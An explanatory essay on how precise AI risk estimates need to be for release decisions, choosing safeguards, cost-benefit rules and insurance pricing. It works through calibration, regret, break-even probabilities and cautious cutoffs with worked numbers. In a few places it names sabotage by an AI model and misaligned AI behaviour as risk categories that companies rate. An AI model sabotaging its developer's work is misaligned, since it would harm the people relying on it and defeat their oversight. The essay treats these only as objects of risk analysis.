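# How accurate an AI risk estimate must be for the decision it informs

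## Risk estimates, their errors and the decisions they feed

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability that an AI system will cause, or help someone to cause, a harm of a given severity over a given period. The probability may be a number or a verbal level such as "low". AI developers, government bodies, academic researchers and insurers make these estimates and use them in four kinds of decision: whether to release a model, which safeguards to build first, whether a rule or safeguard is worth its cost, and what to charge for an insurance policy. For each decision, the accuracy required depends on how far the estimate can be from the true probability before the person relying on it makes the wrong choice, and on how serious the consequences of that choice would be.

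### The parts of an estimate

Safety engineers define risk by probability and severity together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a definition that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. An estimate also needs a time period, since a 1% chance per year is a very different risk from a 1% chance per century.

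One recent survey specifies all of these parts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. One kind was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems able to do mass harm through such things as weapons design, deception or cyberattack. The panel's average probability that these would cause a catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, was 21.5%. This figure covers the five years from late 2025 and assumes that organizations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. It no longer applies if any of these terms change. Severity is the least precisely defined term. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, so an expert thinking about money and an expert thinking about authoritarian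 rule could have been rating rather different events. They also describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

Companies often prefer to describe risks in words rather than numbers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk of sabotage by its own systems "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. By August it had raised its estimate for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These labels don't show how much the risk grew, which could have doubled or increased a hundredfold. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell objects to verbal estimates partly for this reason. In *Quantitative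 Risk Analysis* (2025), she argues that they do not allow a rational comparison of risks and often mix the facts with the feelings of whoever chose the adjective.

A model's score on a test of dangerous skills is not a risk estimate, because it gives neither a probability of harm nor an amount of harm. Touzet and colleagues treat such scores as inputs to a calculation of risk.

### Absolute and marginal risk

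A probability can describe the total risk or only the risk that one model adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the first absolute risk and the second marginal risk, defined as the difference from a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI models, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

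Suppose the yearly chance of some large cyberattack would be 1% without AI, is 1.5% with the models now on sale, and will be 1.6% once a new model joins them. The absolute risk after the release is 1.6%. The increase is 0.1 percentage points measured against today's market and 0.6 points measured against a world without AI, though most of the 0.6 comes from models that others have already released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found in a review of safety policies that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they mean. Ten releases that each add 0.1 points raise the total by a full point, which is the "boiling frog" effect that Williams and colleagues warn about.

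Anthropic has its own definitions of marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk is the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This hypothetical level could be well below the actual total if other developers are less careful.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an absolute amount instead of a percentage of the baseline, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

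### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to count past events. When a system is too new to have a record, analysts use the record of a similar system. Paté-Cornell gives the example of the first nuclear power plants, for which the best available experience came from the reactors in early US Navy submarines.

There are few past cases of the gravest AI harms to count, and little data to borrow from elsewhere. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many of the potential harms have neither happened nor been meaningfully imagined. Even so, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. But bounds of this kind are loose. Thirty years without an event make a yearly chance of 10% implausible, but are consistent with both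 1% and 0.01%.

Analysts can instead break the path to harm into steps and estimate each one. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from a success. Suppose that without AI, 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, an attempt has to pass three steps with chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, and a success does $2 million of damage. The expected result is six successes from 200 attempts, or $12 million of damage a year. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of passing the last step, the expected result is 24 successes from 400 attempts, or $48 million. The model's marginal risk is the difference, $36 million a year.

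*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It estimates marginal risk by comparing no significant use of AI with full use by every attacker in the scenario, a much larger change than the release of one more model.

Errors compound when an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If each of five probabilities is 50% too high, their product is 7.6 times too high. The steps may also depend on one another. If two safeguards each fail in 1 of 100 attacks, independently of each other, both fail in 1 of 10,000. If the second fails in half the attacks where the first fails, both fail in 1 of 200. Paté-Cornell stresses such dependence because ignoring it can make a system look far safer than it is.

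Expert judgment fills the remaining gaps, and in AI it fills most of them. Murray and colleagues take a task from a standard test of AI skills and ask specialists how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at this step if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Each specialist gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The group then discusses the answers, and everyone may revise theirs. This kind of structured procedure is called expert elicitation. A computer draws random values from the resulting ranges and runs the whole chain many times. The runs produce a spread of possible yearly losses, which gives the chance of exceeding any given loss.

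The team also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by falsifying three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but it comes from one person in a field with plenty of data, and it is much weaker evidence that the other nine figures were right.

### Calibration and ordering

Risk estimates can be good in two separate ways, calibration and ordering. Estimates are calibrated if, for every value of *b*, events given a probability of about *b* happen at a rate of *b*. This is the usual definition, which Jessica Hullman gives in a blog post on calibration and decision-making. Ordering is good if larger risks get larger estimates, whatever the numbers are. Statisticians call this discrimination.

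The table shows invented forecasts for four kinds of AI deployment, with 1,000 cases of each.

| Deployment | Harmful events in 1,000 cases | Calibrated forecast | Every forecast times five | Forecasts with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 20 | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 50 | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| D | 100 | 10% | 50% | 2% |

Multiplying every forecast by five makes them badly calibrated. A 50% chance of harm for deployment D implies 500 harmful events in 1,000 cases, but only 100 occur. The ranking doesn't change, with D still the most dangerous and A the least, and D still looks ten times as risky as A.

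Forecasts can also be calibrated without ranking cases by risk. Across all 4,000 cases there are 180 harmful events, or 4.5%. A forecaster who answered "4.5%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but would give no help in telling D from A. Hullman points out that calibration is enough for good decisions only when the decision-maker knows nothing about the case except the forecast. Someone who could see which deployment was which would do better not to rely on the 4.5%.

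Both properties are easy to check here because there are thousands of cases. Nobody can check them this way for a catastrophe that may happen once or never.

### Common and independent error

The factor of five in the table is a common error, which multiplies all the estimates being compared by the same amount. The last column has independent errors, which differ from one estimate to the next without pattern. The estimate for A is five times the true value, B's is half, C's is double and D's is a fifth. These errors have no overall direction, but they change the ranking, so that D, the most dangerous deployment, drops to third place.

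A little algebra shows why. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the true probabilities of two harms, *c* the common error, and *u₁* and *u₂* the independent errors. The estimates are *c* × *u₁* × *p₁* and *c* × *u₂* × *p₂*. Divide one by the other and *c* cancels, leaving (*u₁*/*u₂*) × (*p₁*/*p₂*). A common error of any size leaves the ratio correct, while independent errors pass straight into it. (This works for small probabilities only, since nothing can multiply a 30% chance by five.)

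Real estimates contain both errors that shift many estimates together and errors that affect only one. A panel that expects AI to advance faster than it does will tend to overrate many risks at once, and a severity scale with badly placed thresholds can shift a whole set of answers. If an analyst misreads the evidence on one step of one attack, the error affects only that estimate. Asking more experts reduces the effect of their individual mistakes, because these partly cancel in the average, but it doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

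The distinction also matters for marginal risk. Williams and colleagues hold that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. This is true to the extent that the two estimates share the same errors. In the example of the 50 criminal groups, the true damage was $12 million a year without AI and $48 million with it. If both estimates are three times too high, they overstate the increase threefold but still correctly show an increase. If the estimate without AI is three times too high and the estimate with AI is three times too low, the estimates are $36 million and $16 million, and the AI model appears to have reduced the damage.

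### Four decisions about one release

Suppose a developer can release a finished model or withhold it. Releasing it brings society a benefit of $1 billion and, with probability *p*, a loss of $1 trillion. Withholding it brings neither. Here *p* is a marginal risk, the chance that the release causes a loss that would not otherwise occur, over the whole time the model is in use. The expected value of releasing is $1 billion minus *p* times $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 million if *p* is one in a million, and $10 billion if it is one in a hundred. The example puts every harm into dollars and counts only averages. Paté-Cornell warns that an average is not enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

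The go/no-go decision is whether to release at all. Usually the developer makes it, and in some industries a regulator has to agree. The decision-maker compares the risk estimate with the benefit of going ahead or with a fixed limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites one such limit, the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for the company's risk reports to give its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying a model justify the risks. Many companies use a limit on what a model can do as a stand-in for a limit on risk. For example, Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Either choice can be a mistake. If *p* is really one in a hundred, releasing loses $9 billion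 on average; if it is one in a million, withholding gives up $999 million. Decision theorists call the shortfall from the better option regret, and call the value of *p* at which the two options are equally good the break-even probability.

Safety teams and governments with limited money have a different task. They must compare estimates with one another to rank mitigations by how much risk each removes for its price. Suppose the trillion-dollar loss could come from a terrorist using the model or from sabotage by the model itself, and the budget covers only one safeguard. The safeguard against terrorist use would cut *p* by three in 100,000, and the one against sabotage, at the same price, would cut it by one in 100,000. Choosing the sabotage safeguard by mistake would give up $20 million of expected protection. Verbal risk levels can be too coarse to settle such a choice. In February, Anthropic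 gave sabotage and non-novel chemical and biological weapons the same rating, "very low but not negligible".

A cost-benefit analysis compares the expected loss a safeguard would avert with the safeguard's cost. A regulator might be considering whether to require a safeguard that costs $50 million and halves *p*. If *p* is one in 1,000, the safeguard averts $500 million of expected loss, so rejecting it forgoes a net benefit of $450 million. If *p* is one in 100,000, it averts only $5 million, so requiring it causes a net loss of $45 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the method as poorly suited to settings with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify, both of which are common in frontier AI.

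An insurer has to use the estimate to set a price. No insurer would cover a trillion-dollar loss, but one might agree to pay the first $100 million. The expected payout is then $100,000 if *p* is one in 1,000, and $1 million if it is one in 100. The premium has to cover the expected payout, expenses and a margin for bad years. If the insurer sets the premium too low, it loses money on average and may be unable to pay a claim. If it sets the premium too high, the developer buys from a competitor or goes without cover.

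## Go/no-go thresholds in decision theory

To decide whether to release the model in the example above, a developer only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even probability.

Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *B* the benefit of releasing the model, and *L* the loss if the harm occurs. Releasing is worth *B* − *pL* on average, and withholding is worth zero. Releasing is therefore better when *p* is less than *B*/*L*. With a benefit of $1 billion and a loss of $1 trillion, the break-even probability is one in 1,000, or 0.1%.

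Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to watch a patient or treat an illness the patient may not have. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces the rule to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. The break-even probability of illness is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. Withholding a model corresponds to treatment. Withholding a harmless model costs $1 billion, and withholding one that would have caused the catastrophe saves $999 billion, so the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 999), again 0.1%.

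The rule assumes *B* and *L* are known, but a developer has to estimate them too. If the benefit is really $300 million, the break-even probability is 0.03%. A developer that estimates *p* to within 10% can still make the wrong choice because its estimate of the benefit is three times too high.

### Regret

Suppose the developer releases the model whenever its estimate is below the 0.1% limit. If the estimate and the true probability *p* are on the same side of the limit, the developer makes the right choice and the regret is zero, however inaccurate the estimate. If they are on opposite sides, the regret is the gap between the expected loss and the benefit, |*pL* − *B*|, which depends on *p* but not on the estimate.

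If the estimated risk is 0.01% and the true risk is 0.05%, the estimate is five times too low, but the expected loss of $0.5 billion is still less than the $1 billion benefit, so releasing the model is correct and there is no regret. An estimate of 0.09% when the true risk is 0.11% is only 18% too low, but it leads the developer to release a model it should have withheld. The expected loss is $1.1 billion, so the regret is $0.1 billion. If the estimate is 0.05% and the true risk is 0.5%, the developer again releases wrongly, with an expected loss of $5 billion and a regret of $4 billion.

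Accuracy therefore matters when an error could put the estimate on the wrong side of the limit. A small error can do this when the true risk is near the limit, but the resulting mistake costs little. When the true risk is far from the limit, only a large error can do it, but the mistake costs more. Wrongly withholding the model can cost at most the $1 billion benefit, while wrongly releasing it could cost up to $999 billion if the harm were certain.

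Dominitz and Manski also show how to judge an estimation method before anyone uses it. The method's expected regret is the loss from the wrong choice multiplied by the probability that the estimate falls on the wrong side of the limit. The table applies this to a method that is as likely to be too high as too low and comes within a factor of ten of the truth 90% of the time. Its errors are lognormal, meaning that they form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (…, 0.1, 1, 10, …).

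| True risk | Chance that the estimate is below 0.1% | Regret if it is | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 47% | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion |
| 0.5% | 13% | $4 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 1% | 5% | $9 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 5% | 0.3% | $49 billion | $0.13 billion |

Expected regret is highest when the true risk is about five times the limit. A method this rough will almost always catch a 5% risk, but it misses one in eight risks of 0.5%, and each miss costs $4 billion.

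### Calibration error and decision loss

The usual measures of calibration do not depend on the decision threshold. The most common, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use rain forecasts to explain why this can overstate the harm from miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half, the forecast is 60%, and it rains on 80%. The expected calibration error is 20 percentage points, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts to 20% and 80% would not change what they do on any day.

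Someone with a different limit, such as 30%, would carry an umbrella on every day with a 40% forecast, even though the true chance on those days is too low to justify it. Hu and Wu therefore define a measure that covers every possible user. For a single decision, they calculate how much better the decision-maker would have done with the actual frequency in place of each forecast. Their Calibration Decision Loss is the largest such improvement over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes it as the payoff lost by wrongly assuming that the forecasts are calibrated.

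This loss can be much smaller than the calibration error. If 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 values and every value is wrong by 10 percentage points, the expected calibration error is 0.1. But for a decision with a 50% threshold, only forecasts between about 40% and 60% can lead to the wrong choice, and the average loss is at most about 0.04. In general, Hu and Wu prove that the Calibration Decision Loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the expected calibration error a loose upper bound on the loss.

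Even the upper bound provides little assurance for rare catastrophes. Payoffs in the release example span $1 trillion, from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $999 billion. An expected calibration error of 0.1 percentage points would be excellent in weather forecasting, but here it guarantees only that the average loss per decision is at most 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion, which is twice the benefit of releasing the model.

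Small errors near 0% and 100% can matter in ordinary decisions too. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares an informative but badly calibrated rain forecaster with a perfectly calibrated one who knows very little. The informative forecaster is at least as useful for every decision. This no longer holds if the informative forecaster says 99% when rain is certain and 1% when rain is impossible.

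*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) requires that people be able to estimate a useful measure of calibration from a small sample of predictions and outcomes. There are no recorded outcomes for AI catastrophes, so a developer has to assume a level of error instead of measuring it.

### When the width of the range decides

A developer with a good best guess can still make the wrong choice by ignoring how uncertain the guess is. Suppose its median estimate of *p* is 0.03%, and it is 90% sure that the true value is between 0.003% and 0.3%. The median is well under the limit, but the expected loss depends on the mean of *p*. The mean is higher than the median because a value ten times the median raises the average by far more than a value one tenth of the median lowers it.

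For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by *e* to the power *σ*²/2, where *σ* measures the spread. If the 90% range extends a factor of *k* above and below the median, *σ* is the natural logarithm of *k* divided by 1.645. For a factor of 10, *σ* is 1.40 and the mean is 2.7 times the median, or about 0.08%, so releasing the model gains $0.2 billion on average. For a factor of 30, *σ* is 2.07 and the mean is 8.5 times the median, or about 0.25%, so releasing loses $1.5 billion on average even though the best guess is the same. The average gain becomes a loss at a factor of about 13.

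In the wider case, there is a 72% chance that the true risk is below the limit, but releasing the model would be a bad bet because the other 28% includes some very large risks. The top 5% of the distribution accounts for two thirds of the mean. If the developer could rule out every value above 0.9%, the mean would fall to 0.09% and releasing would be the right choice. The decision therefore depends on the highest values, which specialists know least about.

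### Moving the cutoff

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, study a decision-maker who knows how large the errors in a set of forecasts might be, but not their direction. Their example is a treatment worth giving when the risk of illness is above 5%, because the benefit to a sick patient is 19 times the harm to a healthy one. A doctor who doesn't treat a patient with a predicted risk of 4% will regret it if the forecast is too low. If the doctor instead treats everyone above 3% and the forecasts are too high, many patients will get treatment they don't need.

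They recommend the cutoff that minimizes the worst possible regret. The cutoff is the estimate at which the decision-maker changes course, and it can differ from the limit, which applies to the true risk. In the release example, refusing to release corresponds to treating the patient. Let *t* be the limit, *c* the cutoff and *α* the largest possible gap between an estimate and the true risk.

The worst wrongful release has an estimate just below *c* and a true risk of *c* + *α*, which is *c* + *α* − *t* over the limit. The worst wrongful refusal has an estimate just above *c* and a true risk of *c* − *α*, which is *t* − *c* + *α* under the limit. These are equal when *c* = *t*, so there is no reason to move the cutoff. But a probability can't be negative. When *α* is larger than *t*, a wrongful refusal can be at most *t* under the limit, and lowering the cutoff reduces the worst wrongful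 release without making the worst wrongful refusal any worse. The two balance when *c* + *α* − *t* = *t*. For limits in the lower half of the scale, the cutoff is therefore:

- *c* = *t* if *α* is no larger than *t*;
- *c* = 2*t* − *α* if *α* is between *t* and 2*t*;
- *c* = 0 if *α* is 2*t* or more.

In the medical example, possible errors of seven percentage points lower the cutoff from 5% to 3%, so the doctor should treat the patient at an estimate of 4%. When the cutoff is near 100%, possible errors raise it instead.

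For the AI release, *t* is 0.1%. If estimates can be wrong by 0.15 percentage points, the cutoff falls to 0.05%. The worst wrongful release then has a true risk of 0.2%, and its regret is $1 billion, the same as the regret of the worst wrongful refusal. If the cutoff stayed at 0.1%, the worst regret would be $1.5 billion. If estimates can be wrong by 0.2 percentage points, the developer should refuse release whatever the estimate.

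The formula is stricter when the decision-maker knows only the average error, because all of the error could fall on a few estimates. If the average *α* is larger than *t*, the cutoff becomes 1 + *α* − *α*/*t*, or the lowest risk category if that is higher. With a limit of 0.1%, an average error of 0.1 percentage points doesn't change the cutoff, but an average error of 0.1001 points lowers it almost to zero.

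Rothblum and Yona tested their cutoffs on records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. They fitted a standard statistical model to 80% of the patients and used the rest to check it. The model was well calibrated overall. The cutoff based on average error improved decisions slightly, but the one based on maximum error often made them worse. The largest errors were among the few high-risk patients, but this second cutoff was set as if errors were that large everywhere, including among low-risk patients for whom the forecasts were useful.

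The cautious cutoff helped more when the forecasts were poor. When the model had learned from few patients, using it with the ordinary cutoff did harm, and the cautious cutoff reduced that harm. When the model had more data, assuming a large error led to worse decisions than using the ordinary cutoff. The model was also badly calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen before or on arrival at hospital. For some limits, using its forecasts for these patients was worse than treating everyone or treating no one, and a cutoff that allowed for an average error of 20 percentage points removed almost all of this harm.

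*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) places such rules on a scale between trusting a forecast completely and ignoring it to prepare for the worst. In tests on two datasets, the paper's cautious rule did better than trusting the forecast completely when conditions changed after training, and only slightly worse when they didn't.

All these tests had outcomes to learn from, but an AI developer has to choose *α* by judgment. Percentage points are an awkward unit for *α* because specialists tend to disagree about small risks by factors. The same balancing works if the truth can be up to *k* times higher or lower than the estimate. The cutoff that minimizes the worst regret is then 2*t*/(*k* + 1/*k*), which is about 0.02% when *k* is 10 and the limit *t* is 0.1%.

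### Testing the mean or the upper end

A developer that reports a range has to decide which number to compare with the limit. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1997), intended its guideline on reactor damage to be compared with mean estimates. In separate guidance, the NRC tells staff and plant operators to consider how uncertainty affects that comparison. A more cautious approach requires the upper end of the range to be below the limit. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, describes conservatism as "being on the safe side", for example by assuming a higher radiation dose than the best estimate.

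Dominitz and Manski describe a third option, which needs only the lowest and highest plausible values of *p*. Releasing causes the most regret if the highest value is true, and withholding causes the most if the lowest is true. To minimize the maximum regret, the developer should release when the midpoint of the two values is below the limit. For a range of 0.003% to 0.3%, the midpoint is about 0.15%, which is above the limit, so the developer should withhold the model.

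The table gives the highest median that would pass each test with a limit of 0.1%. It assumes lognormal distributions and uses the ends of the 90% range as the lowest and highest values.

| 90% range, either way | Testing the mean | Testing the midpoint | Testing the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.080% | 0.060% | 0.033% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.038% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| Factor of 30 | 0.012% | 0.007% | 0.003% |

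Each test creates a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. For a factor of ten, the median has to be 2.7 times below the limit to pass on the mean, and ten times below to pass on the upper end. (The upper end isn't always stricter. If the range is wider than a factor of about 220 either way, the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than the top of its 90% range.)

The wider margin leads to more needless refusals. If 100 models each had a median risk estimate of 0.03% and a range of a factor of ten, all of them would pass on the mean and fail on the upper end. If the ranges are right, about 80 would have a true risk below the limit, and releasing those would bring a net benefit of $57 billion. Releasing the other 20 would bring a net loss of $37 billion. Judging the models by the upper end would avoid the loss but give up the benefit, at a net cost of $20 billion.

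But if the developers are overconfident and the real uncertainty is a factor of 30, all 100 models still pass on the reported mean, and releasing them loses about $150 billion. Testing the upper end of the range prevents this loss. On these figures, the stricter test is worth its cost if there is more than about a 12% chance that the ranges are too narrow by this much.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, favor adequate safety margins and erring on the side of safety, partly because estimates of rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests a larger margin for more serious and irreversible harms. But the calculation already accounts for seriousness, because a larger *L* lowers the break-even probability. An extra margin needs a further reason,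 such as an aversion to the worst outcomes or doubts about the reported range. Irreversibility can also be a reason, because a developer can't undo a catastrophe, but if it withholds a model and a better estimate comes in lower, it can release the model then and lose only the benefit of the intervening months.

Partial release is another possibility. Dominitz and Manski note that a decision-maker who can divide people between two treatments minimizes the maximum regret by using both. For the range of 0.003% to 0.3%, this would mean releasing the model to about a third of its users, which cuts the maximum regret from $0.97 billion to $0.65 billion. The calculation assumes that risk and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of users. This may be wrong for risk, since a single attacker with access could be enough to cause the harm.

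### The incentive to underestimate

A limit on estimated risk gives companies that make their own estimates a reason to keep them low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies can use the uncertainty and subjectivity of the process to get the result they want. The temptation is strongest when an estimate is just above the limit, because a small change would then allow the release. A company that can get away with estimating a third of the true risk can release a model with a true risk of up to 0.3%, at a cost of up to $2 billion. If a regulator divided the limit by three to compensate, an honest company that correctly estimated its risk at 0.04% would have to give up a release worth $0.6 billion.

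Tests that account for uncertainty also reward companies for claiming to be more certain than they are. A company can keep the same best guess and narrow its stated range from a factor of ten to a factor of three. This doubles the highest median that passes a test on the mean and more than triples the highest median that passes a test on the upper end.

Regulators can check a company's risk estimates by requiring it to explain its reasoning in detail, for example in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. This takes expertise and money, and regulators may have to produce estimates of their own. Companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them, but governments have intelligence about who might want to carry out an attack.

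Companies could also be made to use more assessors, including outsiders, and to divide the estimate between them. For a biological attack, separate groups might each judge how much a model helps with one stage, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage is less able to steer the total towards a chosen result. This protects less well if all the assessors lean the same way, because their errors then compound. The company may also choose the stages and the assessors.

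A company without a risk limit can still be tempted to justify releasing a risky model, because it can look at its estimate first and then decide that this much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists preventing this reasoning as one advantage of setting a limit in advance. With a fixed limit, the company would have to distort the estimate to justify the release, and outsiders can examine an estimate more easily than an unstated view of what is acceptable.

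Another way to weaken the incentive to understate risk is to make the consequence of exceeding the limit milder. A company whose estimate is above the limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, instead of having its release blocked automatically. The company then gains less by understating the risk, but the limit also gives less protection when the estimate is honest and the risk is too high.

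## Ranking mitigations when the estimates are noisy

A developer can rarely afford every safeguard for a model, so it should rank them by how much risk each removes per dollar. This ranking can differ from a ranking of the risks by size. Suppose two harms are equally severe, with probabilities of 1% and 0.2%. One safeguard would cut the probability of the first harm by 10%, or 0.1 percentage points. Another, at the same price, would cut the probability of the second by 80%, or 0.16 points. The second safeguard is the better purchase, although the risk it addresses is only a fifth as large.

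A safeguard's value per dollar is *p* × *f* × *L*/*C*, where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it occurs, *f* the fraction of the risk that the safeguard removes, and *C* its cost. Ranking by the size of the risk uses only *p* and *L*. In *Ranking Risk Inequities*, Graham and Richardson call the resulting policy "worst-first", which gives the most money to the risks at the top of the list. Similarly, the international standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarize it, recommends that organizations allocate effort in proportion to expected harm.

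The risk analyst Tony Cox simulated both approaches in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (2012). Ranking by the size of the risk removed as little as 60% of the maximum risk that the same budget could have removed. Ranking by risk removed per dollar achieved 98–100% of the maximum, except with the smallest budgets. Small budgets are a problem because a developer can't buy part of a safeguard. Suppose it has $10 million, and a $2 million safeguard averts $40 million of expected loss while a $10 million one averts $150 million. The cheaper safeguard averts more per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for the other, which averts far more in total.

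Forecasters have estimated how much risk safeguards would remove in at least one area of AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that it fell back close to the original level with measures such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and safeguards on the models. Together these measures would cut the annual risk by roughly 1.2 percentage points. To rank them, a government would also need to know how much each reduces the risk alone and what it costs.

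*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents, found that they gave higher priority to risks they didn't know how to mitigate than to risks with a straightforward fix. If priority determines spending, this is close to the opposite of ranking by risk removed per dollar, because easy fixes are often cheap. But a team may also worry less about a risk because it already plans to fix it.

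*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* orders mitigations without estimating probabilities. It uses the level at which a mitigation acts as a rough guide to its effectiveness, starting with the training data, then moving to the model, the system around it and the wider ecosystem. This ordering does not account for cost or the size of the risk.

### How often errors change the order

If every probability is off by the same factor, a ranking by risk removed per dollar doesn't change, just as a ranking of risks doesn't. When two safeguards address the same harm, *p* and *L* are the same for both, so any error in them cancels. A team choosing between two filters against bioweapons misuse therefore needs to know which would stop more attacks per dollar, but doesn't need a good estimate of how likely an attack is. Choosing between a filter against bioweapons and a monitor for sabotage is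 harder, because errors in two different probabilities matter.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but presents its comparisons within and between scenarios as a proof of concept. The comparisons are more reliable than the numbers only if the estimates being compared share most of their errors, and the study's results give some reason to doubt this. Human experts and language models both made estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses, and the humans' estimates of how much AI increases total risk were in some cases more than ten times higher. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the language models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the humans are right, estimates from language models will understate the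 risk most in scenarios where AI mainly adds attackers or makes each attack more damaging, which could change how the scenarios rank.

The chance that independent errors reverse two options depends on how far apart the options are and how large the errors are. Let *R* be the true value of the better option divided by that of the worse one. Suppose each estimate has an independent lognormal error with standard deviation *σ* on the natural logarithm scale. The logarithm of the estimated ratio is then ln *R* plus the difference between the two errors. This difference has a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*√2, because the variances of independent errors add. The options swap places if the difference is below −ln *R*, which has probability

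Φ(−ln *R* / (*σ*√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

If one standard deviation is a factor of 3, about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 3 of the truth and 90% are within a factor of 6. For two options that differ threefold, *σ* and ln *R* are both ln 3, so the chance of a swap is Φ(−0.71), or 24%. The table gives the chance of a swap in other cases and the share of the better option's protection that a swap would lose. The last two columns show the average loss, which is the chance multiplied by this share.

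| True ratio | Chance of a swap, errors of a factor of 3 | Chance of a swap, errors of a factor of 10 | Protection lost in a swap | Average loss, factor of 3 | Average loss, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48% | 49% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 45% | 33% | 13% | 15% |
| 3 | 24% | 37% | 67% | 16% | 25% |
| 10 | 7% | 24% | 90% | 6% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 8% | 99% | 0.2% | 8% |

When two options are nearly equal, noisy estimates rank them correctly only about half the time, but choosing the wrong one loses little of the protection. When they differ a hundredfold, choosing the wrong one would lose almost all of the protection, but the estimates are unlikely to reverse their order. The average loss is highest between these extremes, but even there a rough ranking is better than none. For options that differ tenfold, choosing at random would lose 45% of the protection on average,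 and using estimates with errors of a factor of 10 reduces this to 22%.

A small share of the protection can still be worth a lot of money. In the opening example, the two safeguards reduce the risk by 0.16 and 0.1 percentage points, and errors of a factor of 3 would reverse their ranking 38% of the time. If the harm is a trillion-dollar loss, each reversal gives up $600 million of expected protection.

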